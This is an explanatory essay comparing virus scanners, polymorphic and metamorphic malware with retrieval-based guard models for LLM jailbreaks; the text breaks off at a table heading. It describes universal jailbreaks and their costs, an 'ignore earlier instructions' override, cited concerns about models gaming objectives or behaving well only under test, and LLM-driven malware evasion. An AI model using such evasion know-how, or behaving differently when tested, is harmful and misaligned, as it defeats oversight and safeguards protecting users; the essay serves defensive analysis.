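# Antivirus signatures, polymorphic malware and the limits of guard models that retrieve stored jailbreaks

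## Virus scanners, guard models and the argument from one to the other

Antivirus software, also called a virus scanner, examines the files on a computer and blocks those that contain malware, which is software written to do harm. A guard model is a separate model that does a comparable job for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The guard model screens the language model's prompts or its output and blocks what is unsafe.

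Some guard models, which are only a few years old as a technology, store past attacks and look up the ones most similar to each new prompt. The earliest virus scanners, which date back to the late 1980s, worked in much the same way, and they ran into trouble once malware began to rewrite itself with every copy. Whether these recent guards face the same trouble depends on how similar the two kinds of detector are.

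### What a virus scanner does

The first virus scanners searched each file for exact sequences of bytes that occurred in known viruses. Such a sequence is a *signature*, a stored pattern that marks any file containing it as known malware. For example, a run of thirty bytes could be a signature if it occurs in one virus and in no ordinary program. According to course notes on malware from Rutgers University, analysts at a security company run each new sample on an isolated machine, watch what it does, pick out bytes that appear unique to it and add them to a database. The scanner then checks every file that a user opens, saves or downloads against millions of entries.

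A signature match is almost certainly correct and identifies the exact malware, and ordinary software very rarely triggers one. But somebody has to catch and analyse the malware before writing a signature for it, and until then users have no protection. A *variant*, a new form of a known attack that keeps its purpose but changes its appearance, may also lack the stored bytes.

How much a signature can detect depends on how broadly the word is defined. The security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has more than one definition under *signature*. One gives a binary string in a virus as its example. Another covers any set of characteristics that can identify known malware and some new malware. The broader definition matters when the stored pattern is the meaning of a sentence rather than a string of bytes.

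*Heuristic detection* flags a program for suspicious structure or behaviour, without a match to a known sample. A scanner might give a program points for hooking the keyboard, hiding its windows and opening network connections, then flag it if the total passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also blocks more legitimate programs. Commercial products now combine several methods. They allow files from trusted publishers, block files with a known malware signature and run heuristic checks on the rest. If a file looks suspicious after those checks, they test it in an isolated machine. Antivirus products have therefore long been able to catch malware that signatures alone would miss.

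### Jailbreaks, and where a guard model sits

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model give output it should refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a jailbreak prompt into the payload, which is the harmful question, and the exploit, which is the surrounding text that fools the model, often a role-playing script. Some exploits work with almost any payload. People post these *universal* jailbreaks on websites and others copy them, so defenders store the text because they are likely to see it again.

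Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks, put the attacker's aim formally. Let *P* be a prompt, *R* the language model's response and *G* a harmful goal, and let Judge(*R*, *G*) be true when the response meets the goal. The attacker looks for the *P* that makes

Pr[Judge(*R*, *G*) = true]

as large as possible. It is a probability because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A guard adds a second function, Assess, which returns either "allow" or "block", and on "block" the user gets a refusal. If the guard reads prompts, a jailbreak succeeds only when

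Assess(*P*) = allow and Judge(*R*, *G*) = true.

An attacker can disguise a request so heavily that the guard does not recognise it, but the language model still has to understand the same prompt.

A guard can read a language model's prompts, its responses, or its internal state while it computes. Piet and colleagues point out that defenders can update a separate guard much more often than a frontier model, which is so slow and expensive to retrain that its safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months. Developers use both guards and safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes blocking safeguards and monitoring as well as work on the model's own alignment.

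A guard that looks up past attacks compares texts by their *embeddings*, because comparing them letter by letter would miss any rewording. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. "How do I open a lock without the key?" and "What's the trick to picking a lock?" share few words but should have similar embeddings. *Retrieval* means searching a collection for the entries closest to a new item. The guard in *From static to adaptive* (2025), for instance, compares a model's internal numbers for a new prompt with those it has stored from earlier attacks and harmless prompts. The collection is the guard's *memory store*, and each stored case, with its label, is an *exemplar*. A defender can add exemplars without retraining anything.

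Two figures describe how well a defence works. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful prompts that get past it. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4% in November 2026 for jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons. The *false refusal rate* is the share of harmless prompts that the defence blocks. At 0.1%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day blocks a thousand of them. The two rates need to be read together, since a guard that blocks everything lets no attack through. Wang and colleagues also separately count the attacks that the guard passes as safe, whether or not the language model then complies, which is a fairer measure of the guard itself.

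### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on a memory store goes as follows, with the last premise as its conclusion.

1. Detectors that match stored patterns miss variants that share no stored pattern.
2. A guard that improves by adding retrieved exemplars is such a detector.
3. Attackers can produce such variants more cheaply than defenders can store them.
4. So the guard has the same *coverage ceiling* as a signature scanner, meaning the highest share of future attacks that a detector can catch from what it has stored.

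Premise 1 is true almost by definition, so it shows little about how limited a guard is. That depends on how much each stored pattern covers. A byte signature covers only files that contain those exact bytes. An exemplar covers every prompt whose embedding is close enough to its own, which might be a handful of near-copies or most of the ways to word the same trick. If it covers most of them, premise 1 still holds for the guard but limits it little.

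Premise 2 would be false if the guard could block attacks that are unlike anything in its store, for instance because the model reading the exemplars could infer from them what attacks generally aim to do. There is some reason to expect this of learned detectors. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025), in which Cisco researchers model a protection platform on malware defence, says that such detectors tend to generalise better than signatures.

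But learned detectors also get worse over time. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of a collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts from 2023 and did not update it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This decline is modest, but the study assumes attackers who do not know about the detector or do not write their prompts to get around it. An *adaptive attacker*, who studies a defence and designs attacks against it, would presumably evade the detector more often.

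Premise 3 would be false if finding a new working variant took an attacker more work than noticing, labeling and storing it took the defender, or if one new exemplar blocked so many variants that the easy-to-find ones ran out.

The cost of attacking a model now varies widely from one model to another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. Its testers broke known jailbreak techniques into parts, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding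 one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

Some models also take longer to jailbreak than they used to. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though every system tested still broke eventually. The $14,000 figure doesn't guarantee security either. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), published five days after the leaderboard, mentions a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also maintain that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. If that holds for memory stores, it counts against premise 3.

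These figures measure how hard it is to break a whole system of safeguards for the first time. They don't directly measure what premise 3 is about, which is how hard it is to produce the next variant once the defender has stored the last one. That may be far easier, because the attacker already has a working attack and only has to alter it.

### Lessons already drawn from computer security

Williams-King, Le and colleagues made a broader comparison with computer security in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (January 2025). They see safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a trained model to refuse, as one side of an arms race in which defenders patch each attack after it appears, often slowly. For 22 months, a single plain sentence telling OpenAI's models to ignore their earlier instructions was enough to override what developers had told them to do.

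The paper consists of six parallels. The one closest to premise 3 likens the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, attacks the defender has never seen before. Williams-King and colleagues argue that a defender cannot stay ahead as long as new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences. Another parallel compares prompt injection, in which a user disguises text as the developer's instructions, with memory corruption. In the latter, an attacker gets a program to overwrite its own memory and often to run data as code. Decades of patching did not eliminate memory corruption. The lasting remedies were to prove the code correct or to write it in a language that prevents the error, such as Rust or Go.

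They also compare fine-tuning to the security that engineers added to internet routing long after its design, and say that both have gaps. Their evidence for gaps in fine-tuning is uneven. ChatGPT 4o-mini refused a request in plain English and replied when they re-encoded it, but the reply was mostly nonsense. GPT-4o did give a usable reply to a request in Japanese for an answer in English. The other parallels concern AI systems that game their objectives, the need for formal guarantees where failure would be catastrophic, and models that might behave well only when tested. The last of these parallels is the closest the paper comes to virus scanning, and it is with malware that checks whether it is running inside an analyst's virtual machine and, if so, does nothing suspicious.

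Williams-King and colleagues recommend leaving the arms race. They say developers should keep their own instructions strictly apart from users' text, verify a model's results separately and never infer safety from a test environment alone. In the longer run, they want systems with guarantees built in from the start. For example, a neural network might output a proof that a proposed action is harmless, and a short conventional program would check the proof. They concede that the theorems worth proving involve things like human intentions, which are hard to formalise. They predict that attackers will keep winning until more principled defences arrive.

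The paper includes no experiments to support that prediction, and the evidence since then is mixed. FAR.AI attributes the success of the two models that held up in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, with no redesign from first principles. The GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreak suggests the prediction may still be right, but layered defences seem to have helped more than it implied.

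The paper does not discuss signatures, self-rewriting malware, separate guard models, retrieval or false alarms. This omission matters most for estimating how much effort defence takes. Williams-King and colleagues assume a defender who must typically fine-tune a model to answer a new attack, which takes substantial effort, whereas a defender with a memory store adds an entry. The imbalance between attack and defence should therefore be smaller with a memory store, but an analogy with zero-day exploits cannot be used to estimate how much smaller.

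Other writers have borrowed single techniques from computer security. Vörös, writing for the antivirus company Sophos in *Locking it down*, compares reused jailbreaks to rainbow tables, which are precomputed lists that let a thief crack many stolen passwords at once. Websites defeat these tables by "salting", which means mixing a different random value into each password before storing it. Vörös proposes salting language models because so many companies deploy the same few models that one jailbreak can work against all of them. Piet and colleagues continually retrain a detector as attacks change, a practice they took from research on Android malware and network intrusion.

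Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken in reports of software flaws, coordinated fixes among the affected companies and held back publication until the fixes were out. The jailbreak clearing house could also host shared datasets for training classifiers. It would be of practical use for guards with a memory store, because a company can store only the attacks it invents or hears about. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak in August 2026.

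## Signatures, and how self-rewriting malware escaped them

How much malware one signature can catch depends on which bytes an analyst stores and how strictly the scanner compares them. Neither choice was hard at first, because most early malware was viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs (their hosts), and the first viruses made identical copies. As Nachenberg explains in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997), a sequence of instructions unique to such a virus could serve as its signature, because every infected file contained it.

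Searching whole programs for hundreds of signatures was slow on the computers of the time, so researchers used what viruses had in common to narrow the search. Most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of the host program, and nearly all were shorter than 4 kilobytes, so a scanner could catch the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Later scanners started at the entry point, the first instruction the computer runs, followed any jump from there and searched only where the jump landed.

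### Exact strings, wildcards and checksums

The simplest signature is an exact string of bytes, and a single different byte prevents a match. In the made-up signature 3A 91 0C 5F E2 77, each pair of characters stands for one byte, which has 256 possible values. A *wildcard*, written ??, matches any byte, so 3A 91 ?? 5F E2 77 matches 256 strings, and a second wildcard raises the number to 65,536. Some scanners instead tolerate a set number of wrong bytes anywhere in the string. With one wrong byte allowed, the original signature matches 1,531 strings, which are the signature itself plus 255 alternatives at each of its six positions.

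A *checksum* is a number calculated from a stretch of bytes, and almost any change to the bytes changes it. It lets a scanner verify thousands of bytes while storing only a few. Analysts use checksums of the unchanging parts of a virus to confirm exactly which virus they have, because closely related viruses may need different repairs. A checksum of a whole infected file is much less useful, since the same virus in a different file gives a different number.

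Short strings cause false alarms. If the bytes in programs were random, a string of *k* bytes would match by accident at one position in 256^*k*. In a trillion bytes of ordinary software, a four-byte string would appear about 233 times, while an eight-byte string would have about one chance in 18 million of appearing. Real programs are far from random because compilers produce the same sequences over and over, so analysts need longer strings than this suggests. Sixteen bytes were usually enough for the 16-bit programs of the 1980s and early 1990s, but later programs could need more.

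A scanner that only compares bytes can also mistake data for code. *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a paper by Ször and Ferrie of the antivirus company Symantec, gives the example of a four-byte instruction that many viruses use to check whether a file is a program. The same four bytes can occur inside a longer, unrelated instruction, where they mostly encode a number.

Longer signatures are more likely to miss new variants of a virus. Suppose each byte of a virus has a 2% chance of changing in a new variant, independently of the others. A string of *k* bytes then stays intact with probability 0.98^*k*, which is 85% for 8 bytes, 72% for 16, 52% for 32 and 27% for 64. The best signature is therefore a string that comes from a part of the virus its author is unlikely to change and is just long enough to be absent from ordinary programs.

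### Encrypted viruses

Virus writers soon began to hide the bytes that scanners searched for. Cascade, which appeared in 1988, was one of the first viruses to encrypt itself. It began with a *decryptor*, a short routine that unscrambled the rest of the virus, known as the body. Such viruses usually encrypt each copy with a new key, so the body looks different every time. In Nachenberg's illustration, moving each letter of VIRUS forward by one gives WJSVT, and moving each by two gives XKTWU.

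The decryptor had to stay unencrypted because the computer runs it first, and it was the same in every copy, so scanners could use it as the signature. But decryptors were short, many with only 10 to 15 distinct bytes or a little more. These shorter signatures caused more false alarms and made it easier to mistake one virus for another.

Antivirus companies responded with a second check, nicknamed "x-raying". When a scanner found a suspicious decryptor, it tried several simple decryption methods on the bytes that followed and checked whether a known virus came out. A one-byte key, for instance, takes at most 256 tries. According to Nachenberg, the check often worked because a high percentage of encrypted viruses used schemes that were easy to break.

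Some virus writers then varied the decryptor slightly from copy to copy. Researchers call these viruses *oligomorphic*, from the Greek for "few forms". The Windows virus W95/Memorial could build 96 decryptor patterns. Two of them, shown in course slides from the University of Virginia (2021), differ in the order of some instructions and in the instruction that closes the loop.

Ninety-six signatures would cover every pattern, but an analyst must first find all 96 patterns. If each is equally likely, an analyst who collects infected files at random will have seen about 61 patterns after 96 files, and will need about 494 files on average to see them all. The analyst can instead study the part of the virus that builds decryptors and list everything it can produce. Ször and Ferrie found that some products missed copies of Memorial, and attributed this to the amount of careful manual analysis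 such a virus requires. Most products avoided the problem by decrypting the virus body, which was still constant, and matching a signature there.

These stages are in order of difficulty, which is not quite the order in which they happened. Memorial infects Windows 95 programs, so it appeared years after the first polymorphic viruses, which were more advanced. Those ran on DOS, which Windows replaced. Ször and Ferrie explain that when virus writers moved to Windows, they had to go back to writing viruses as simple as those of several years earlier, because even basic infection methods on Windows were new to them.

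### Polymorphic viruses and the Mutation Engine

In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote 1260, the first in a family of viruses that varied their decryptors far more widely than earlier viruses had. Each decryptor mixed instructions that had no useful effect with the working ones, in too many combinations to list. The virus body was still the same after decryption, but the infected file no longer contained a fixed string long enough for a reliable signature. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* dates the first widespread polymorphic infections to 1991, when the viruses Tequila and Maltese Amoeba spread.

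Writing such a virus took real skill until 1992, when a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine (MtE), a ready-made component, with instructions, that other authors could add to their viruses. Each time the virus infects a program, such an engine generates a new decryptor and encrypts both the virus and itself. Other writers released engines too, and by 1996 researchers knew of 50. Nachenberg says some of the more complex ones could produce "billions of billions of billions" of different decryptors.

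Even a small gap in detection mattered. Ször and Ferrie recall tests by Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some files infected with MtE viruses, occasionally as many as 10%. They note that missed files build up if a user keeps replacing the detected ones from backups. Suppose the virus reinfects the replacements each time, and the scanner misses a tenth of the new infections. After 20 rounds, the scanner will detect only 12% of the infected files on that machine, because the rest carry decryptors it does not recognise.

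Antivirus companies first responded by writing a separate program by hand to detect each virus. Each program looked for the kind of code that the virus's engine produced. Symantec describes this as slow, costly and unreliable. Different engines often generated similar decryptors, and some decryptors were hard to tell from legitimate code. The lasting solution was to run suspect programs in an emulator, a simulated processor, and look for ordinary signatures in the decrypted code. This worked because a polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything else, and its decrypted body is the same in every copy.

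### Why the forms multiply and the database only adds

A small example shows how an engine reaches such large numbers. Suppose a decryptor has five parts, each with several versions that do the same job.

| Part of the decryptor | Interchangeable versions |
|---|---|
| Find the start of the encrypted body | 4 |
| Set how many bytes to decrypt | 4 |
| Decrypt one byte | 3 |
| Move to the next byte | 4 |
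| Repeat until finished | 2 |

Any version of one part works with any version of the others, so there are 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 384 combinations. If the first two parts can also come in either order, the number doubles to 768. An exact signature for the whole decryptor matches only one combination, so a defender needs 768 signatures, which is tedious but feasible.

Suppose there are also ten places in the decryptor that can either stay empty or hold one of seven instructions with no effect. Each place then has eight options, which gives 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. Multiplying that by 768 gives about 825 billion forms. Even at 16 bytes each, exact signatures for all of them would fill about 13 terabytes, and a company that added a million a day would need more than 2,000 years.

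In general, if part *i* has *c*ᵢ versions, the number of forms is

*F* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ.

A virus writer who adds one more part with a few options multiplies *F*, while each exact signature the defender adds covers only one more form.

Writing a signature for each version of each part, rather than for every combination of parts, would take only 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 17 patterns. But each pattern would be only a few bytes long, and ordinary programs also count, step through data and repeat, so the patterns would cause widespread false alarms.

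A single entry can cover many forms. A rule that skips instructions with no effect and looks for all five parts in a valid order would cover all 825 billion. If each entry covers *g* forms, the defender needs at least *F*/*g* entries, and each detail that a signature ignores multiplies *g*. Ször and Ferrie note that polymorphic engines often had flaws in their randomness, so a single wildcard string sometimes detected every copy. However, ignoring more details also raises the risk of matching harmless programs, which limits *g*.

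For the same reason, a virus with many forms can still be detected if enough of its code stays the same. The DOS virus BadBoy shuffled its eight subroutines, which gave 8! = 40,320 possible orders. Win32/Ghost, discovered in May 2000, had ten subroutines and so 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Search strings could detect both viruses because shuffling the subroutines did not change the code inside them.

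Attackers could make a new copy of a polymorphic virus with almost no effort, but Ször and Ferrie say that a new polymorphic virus took weeks or months to write and often had too many bugs to spread, while a researcher might need only minutes or a few days to detect it. So the claim that attackers can produce variants with less effort than defenders need to store them was true of single copies but often false of whole polymorphic families, at least once scanners could reach the virus's constant body.

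### Metamorphic viruses

*Metamorphic* viruses vary their body as well as their decryptor, which is why the virus researcher Igor Muttik called them "bodypolymorphics".

Ször and Ferrie give an exact test for telling polymorphic and metamorphic viruses apart. A virus is polymorphic if, at some moment while it runs, one could take a snapshot of its complete decrypted body. A complex metamorphic virus has no such moment. Even if it also encrypts itself, decryption reveals code that differs from copy to copy.

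Early metamorphic viruses on Windows changed fairly little of their code. W95/Regswap, from December 1998, kept the same instructions but changed which registers (the processor's small internal storage slots) they used. A string with wildcards in the right places could still match it. Win32/Evol, from July 2000, also changed the distinctive constants in its code, so wildcard strings based on those constants stopped matching after the third generation. W95/Zperm, also from 2000, rearranged its code with jumps and added or removed instructions that did nothing. Ször and Ferrie say that search strings cannot detect it in files or in memory.

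The Russian virus writer Zombie released W95/Zmist in early 2001. It takes the host program apart, moves blocks of code aside, inserts itself between them and rebuilds the program so that it still runs. The virus does not alter the host's entry point, which defeats scanners that begin there and follow the first jump. It also varies its own instructions and sometimes adds a polymorphic decryptor. Ször and Ferrie call it one of the most complex viruses ever written and saw no infected program crash in their tests. Because Zmist sits at a random place in the host, the computer sometimes never reaches it, and the virus does not run.

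Simile followed in 2002. Its engine could shrink the virus's code as well as expand it, which kept the virus from growing with every generation.

Even these viruses have code that does the same thing in every copy. In Zperm, the essential instructions still run in the same order, however many jumps separate them. According to Ször and Ferrie, a perfect detector would have to recover those essential instructions from any copy. They conclude that beyond a certain level of metamorphosis, no reasonable number of strings is enough to detect a virus, and a scanner must examine the file's structure, its stream of instructions or its behaviour. Products that took shortcuts often raised too many false alarms.

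### Malware that language models rewrite

Source code, the text that a programmer writes, is much easier to rewrite than the machine code that a computer runs. An early Windows virus, Win32/Apparition, took advantage of this by carrying its own source code. Where it found a compiler, it added or removed junk code and compiled a new copy that looked completely different. The virus never became a major problem. A language model could rewrite source code more freely, since it can reword any part of a program instead of choosing from a fixed list of changes.

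In June 2025, Google found PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script designed to ask Google's Gemini model for new code that antivirus software will not recognise. One version asks Gemini to rewrite the entire script every hour. But the author had disabled the function that would update the script. Google judged that the malware was still in development or testing and could not yet compromise a victim's computer (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2025).

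Hourly rewriting would have its own problems. If 1% of rewrites broke the script and the malware kept no working backup, about a fifth of copies would fail within a day. PROMPTFLUX also contains a fixed key for accessing Gemini, which every new version has to retain in some form. A scanner might be able to search for that key. Google can revoke it, and has disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

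The same report describes PROMPTSTEAL, the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL queries a model for the commands that collect documents and system information, so a scanner cannot find those commands in the file beforehand. It does not use the model to rewrite its own code.

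Google's accounts of a third case, HONESTCUE, conflict. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* says that HONESTCUE prompts Gemini for code that downloads and runs further malware, and that it does not use the model to update itself. HONESTCUE was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group. The May 2026 edition says instead that the malware requests code to modify itself, in almost the same words Google had used for PROMPTFLUX. The February account is probably right, because it rests on a detailed examination of samples.

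Google has seen simpler methods in real attacks. The May edition reports that attackers linked to Russia used two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. The attackers used a language model to write harmless filler code that disguises the purpose of both. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Adding filler code is an old technique, but generating it with a language model is new. The attackers generated the filler while writing the malware, so the malware does not need a model to run. Google listed four families with some form of obfuscation by language models, and described such efforts as "often experimental".

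Google's more recent reports focus on attackers who use AI agents to carry out whole stages of an attack. This was the main finding of its September report, according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), opens with the same trend.

Self-rewriting malware may matter less than attackers who use a model to produce many versions before sending any out. They can test each version and discard the ones that fail, and the malware doesn't need a key to access the model. Older viruses such as Memorial and the MtE viruses carried their engines, so anyone who caught a copy could take the engine apart and work out what else it could produce. Analysts can't do this with a file that a language model rewrote in advance, because it contains only the result.

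## Heuristics and emulation: detecting what a program does

From about 1995, several antivirus companies detected polymorphic viruses by running them in an emulator, a technique called generic decryption. Nachenberg, who developed such a scanner at Symantec, describes three parts: an emulator, an ordinary signature scanner and a control module that sets how long the emulation lasts.

1. The scanner loads the suspect file into a simulated computer with its own memory, where the program cannot harm the real one.
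2. The emulator runs the program from its entry point. In an infected file, the first instructions usually belong to the virus's decryptor or jump to it.
3. The decryptor unscrambles the virus body in the simulated memory, and the scanner keeps track of which areas have changed.
4. At intervals, the signature scanner searches those areas for known viruses.
5. If a signature matches, the scanner reports the virus by name. If not, emulation continues until the control module ends it.

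Step 4 is the string matching that scanners had always done, applied to memory after decryption instead of to the file on disk. The virus decrypts itself, so the complexity of the encryption and the appearance of the decryptor don't matter. For the earlier example engine with 825 billion possible decryptors, one signature from the constant body would cover them all. That signature can also be long, which reduces false alarms. Nachenberg says that researchers could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months.

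Symantec lists three assumptions behind the technique: the virus body is encrypted, the virus must decrypt it before running normally, and the virus takes control as soon as the infected program starts. The second almost has to be true, because a processor can't run encrypted instructions, but a virus writer can write a virus that violates the other two.

### Deciding when to stop

Most files are clean, so a scanner spends most of its time emulating uninfected programs. Nachenberg estimates that emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but a thousand programs would then take three and a half days. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but would miss viruses whose decryptors begin with instructions that do nothing.

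One solution was to keep a running estimate of how likely the file was to be infected, and to continue emulation only while the estimate stayed above zero. In Symantec's example, every file starts at 10%. The estimate rises by 1.2 points when the program overwrites a value before using it, and by 0.5 when it executes a do-nothing instruction. The estimate falls by 5 points if the program goes 100 instructions without writing to memory, and by 15 if it calls the operating system. An ordinary program that soon calls the operating system drops below zero, so emulation stops. If a decryptor has already overwritten five values before using them, its estimate is 16%, so the same call lowers it to 1% and emulation continues.

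Virus writers learned to exploit such rules. According to the 1998 patent *Polymorphic virus detection module*, they added operating-system calls to their decryptors because scanners treated a call as a reason to stop. Changing the rules was also risky. Symantec warns that a set of rules tuned to detect 500 viruses might miss 10 of them after a change meant to catch 5 new ones.

The patent replaces the general rules with a profile of each known virus. Processors of the time had 256 basic types of instruction, and the profile records which appear in the virus's decryptors. Everfire's decryptors used only eight types, while those from an engine called DSCE used 190. When the emulated program executes an instruction outside a virus's profile, the scanner crosses that virus off its list. An empty list means either that the file is clean or that decryption has finished and the virus's body is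 running, so the scanner then searches for signatures. It also stops emulating and searches after 1.5 million instructions, even if viruses remain on the list.

The patent reports a test on 18 polymorphic viruses and engines. For each one, the testers built a profile from 100 infected files and then scanned 100 others with the new system, which detected all of them. They also tried four competing products on 17 of the 18. Each product caught every copy of some of these, from 5 to 15 depending on the product. The test files came from the same viruses as the profiles, so the test doesn't show whether the system can detect new ones. A new engine would need a new profile, just as a new virus needs a new signature.

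Some viruses can escape detection however long the emulator runs them. Nachenberg describes a decryptor that uses instructions specific to one older processor, which an emulator of a newer processor might not run correctly. Emulating every file on 20 different processors would make the scanner unusably slow. Symantec imagines a virus that decrypts itself only half the time, and another in a program that waits for a particular key, which nobody presses inside an emulator. Ször and Ferrie describe real viruses that spread only on certain days or only with a working internet connection. The virus Bistro could run a do-nothing loop millions of times first. Even a million passes through a three-instruction loop would use up the patent's limit twice over. Ször and Ferrie conclude that some viruses will escape any emulated environment, however good it is.

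### Metamorphic viruses in practice

Generic decryption fails against a complex metamorphic virus because the virus never produces a constant body to scan. Researchers instead tried to reverse the virus's changes to its code, or to find features that those changes did not affect.

Some viruses were fairly easy to restore. Zperm scatters its code and links the pieces with jumps, so a scanner can put them back in order by following the jumps, without emulating the other instructions. Fiñones and Fernandez (2006) recommend this for Zperm and similar viruses in *Solving the metamorphic puzzle*. Puron, another Windows virus, always executes the same core instructions in the same order, with jumps and useless instructions in between. Ször and Ferrie detected it by translating its bytes back into instructions and ticking off the core ones as they appeared.

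Fiñones and Fernandez, who worked at the security companies Fortinet and Trend Micro, describe a more general version of this approach. The stored pattern is a sequence of instructions with some details left open. For instance, it can require a number to go into any register and the same register to appear again two steps later. The scanner reconnects the code, discards useless instructions and compares the rest with the pattern. The method is fast because the scanner stops as soon as it finds an instruction that the virus never uses.

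Simile needed more work because it replaces its instructions with longer equivalents. For example, it might put a number on the stack, a temporary storage area, and then take it off into a register, instead of moving it there with one instruction. A scanner can reverse this with a table of equivalents, replacing groups of two or three instructions with their simplest form until different copies look alike. Fiñones and Fernandez call this the perfect solution for Simile, but say it is very hard to implement. They also considered watching for Simile's behaviour in an emulator, but this was slow and missed some copies.

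Scanners could detect other viruses from their calls to the operating system. Evol hides its constants from a scanner that reads the file, but it has to rebuild them before passing them to Windows, and an emulator can pause at that moment and read them. The DOS virus ACG makes certain system calls with the same values in the processor's registers each time, so a scanner can recognise it from enough of these calls. Ször and Ferrie found that most antivirus products still missed ACG sometimes, although it appeared regularly in published tests.

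Checking the structure of a file takes less computation. The encrypted form of Zmist makes an infected file's data section at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk, but the same is true of many legitimate programs that compress themselves. Ször and Ferrie say that checking for a second trace, such as the mark a virus leaves to avoid infecting a file twice, lowers the risk of a false alarm but never removes it.

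For all these methods, somebody had to study the virus first. The defender still stored a description of a known virus, but of its instructions or system calls instead of its bytes. One description could cover every copy of the virus, but writing it could take far more skill than picking out a string.

### Heuristics, behaviour and reputation

Heuristic detection doesn't need a description of a particular virus. In its static form, the scanner examines the file without running it and adds up points for suspicious features:

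score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the file has feature *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that feature. Suppose a scanner gives 2 points for code that can modify itself, 3 for an entry point in an unusual place and 3 for a data section that grows in memory, and flags any file that scores at least 7. A virus with all three features scores 8, so the scanner flags it. A harmless compressed program that has only the last two features scores 6 and passes. If a virus writer removes the self-modifying code, the virus also scores 6. The defender can lower the threshold to 6 to catch it, but the scanner will then flag the compressed program as well.

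A learned classifier makes the same kind of judgement, but an algorithm sets the weights from files that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The classifier can use thousands of features and combine them in more complicated ways than adding them up. It depends on its training examples, but none of them has to closely resemble the new file.

Behaviour monitoring watches a program as it runs on the user's real computer and blocks actions typical of malware, such as encrypting hundreds of documents within a minute. Changing the program's code doesn't help an attacker much if the actions stay the same. But some harmless programs take similar actions, and the malware has already started by the time the monitor can react. In its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), the testing organisation AV-Comparatives found several cases in which a monitor warned about some of the malware's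 files or changes but did not stop the rest, and counted them as failures.

Heuristic detectors can also use emulation. *Network-level polymorphic shellcode detection using emulation* (Polychronakis, Anagnostakis and Markatos, 2006) describes a detector for shellcode, malicious code that an attacker sends over a network to exploit a flaw in a running program. The detector tries to execute incoming network data as if it were a program and flags data that behaves like a decryptor. It needs no stored attacks, so it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. It needs only a simulated processor, because a decryptor only does calculations on its own memory. Running the decrypted code would also require a simulated operating system. Because the detector looks for decryption, it isn't designed to catch unencrypted shellcode.

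File reputation systems rate a file using information such as how many computers have it, how long it has existed and who published it, rather than its content. Polymorphic malware gets a low rating because each copy is a new file that almost nobody else has. A small company's new program can get a low rating on the day of its release for the same reason.

A generic signature, which covers a whole family of malware, is harder to distinguish from a heuristic because both can catch malware that nobody has analysed. Suppose an analyst finds a byte sequence that occurs in all 40 known variants of a family and in no ordinary software. The 41st variant will match if it contains the same sequence. The pattern is still a signature because the analyst took it from known members of the family and a match identifies that family. A rule that flags any program for encrypting documents is a heuristic because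 it describes harmful behaviour in general. Polychronakis and colleagues note that generic signatures can also detect new network attacks that share components with old ones. These signatures stop working when an attacker replaces the shared part.

### How much unseen malware do products catch?

A retrospective test measures how well antivirus products detect malware that appeared after their last update. Testers freeze each product's database on a set date, then test it against newer malware without updates or an internet connection. AV-Comparatives ran such tests for years. The table gives three of them, from *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2010* (2010), *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) and the 2015 edition.

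| Database frozen on | Products | New samples | Method | Share caught | False alarms per product |
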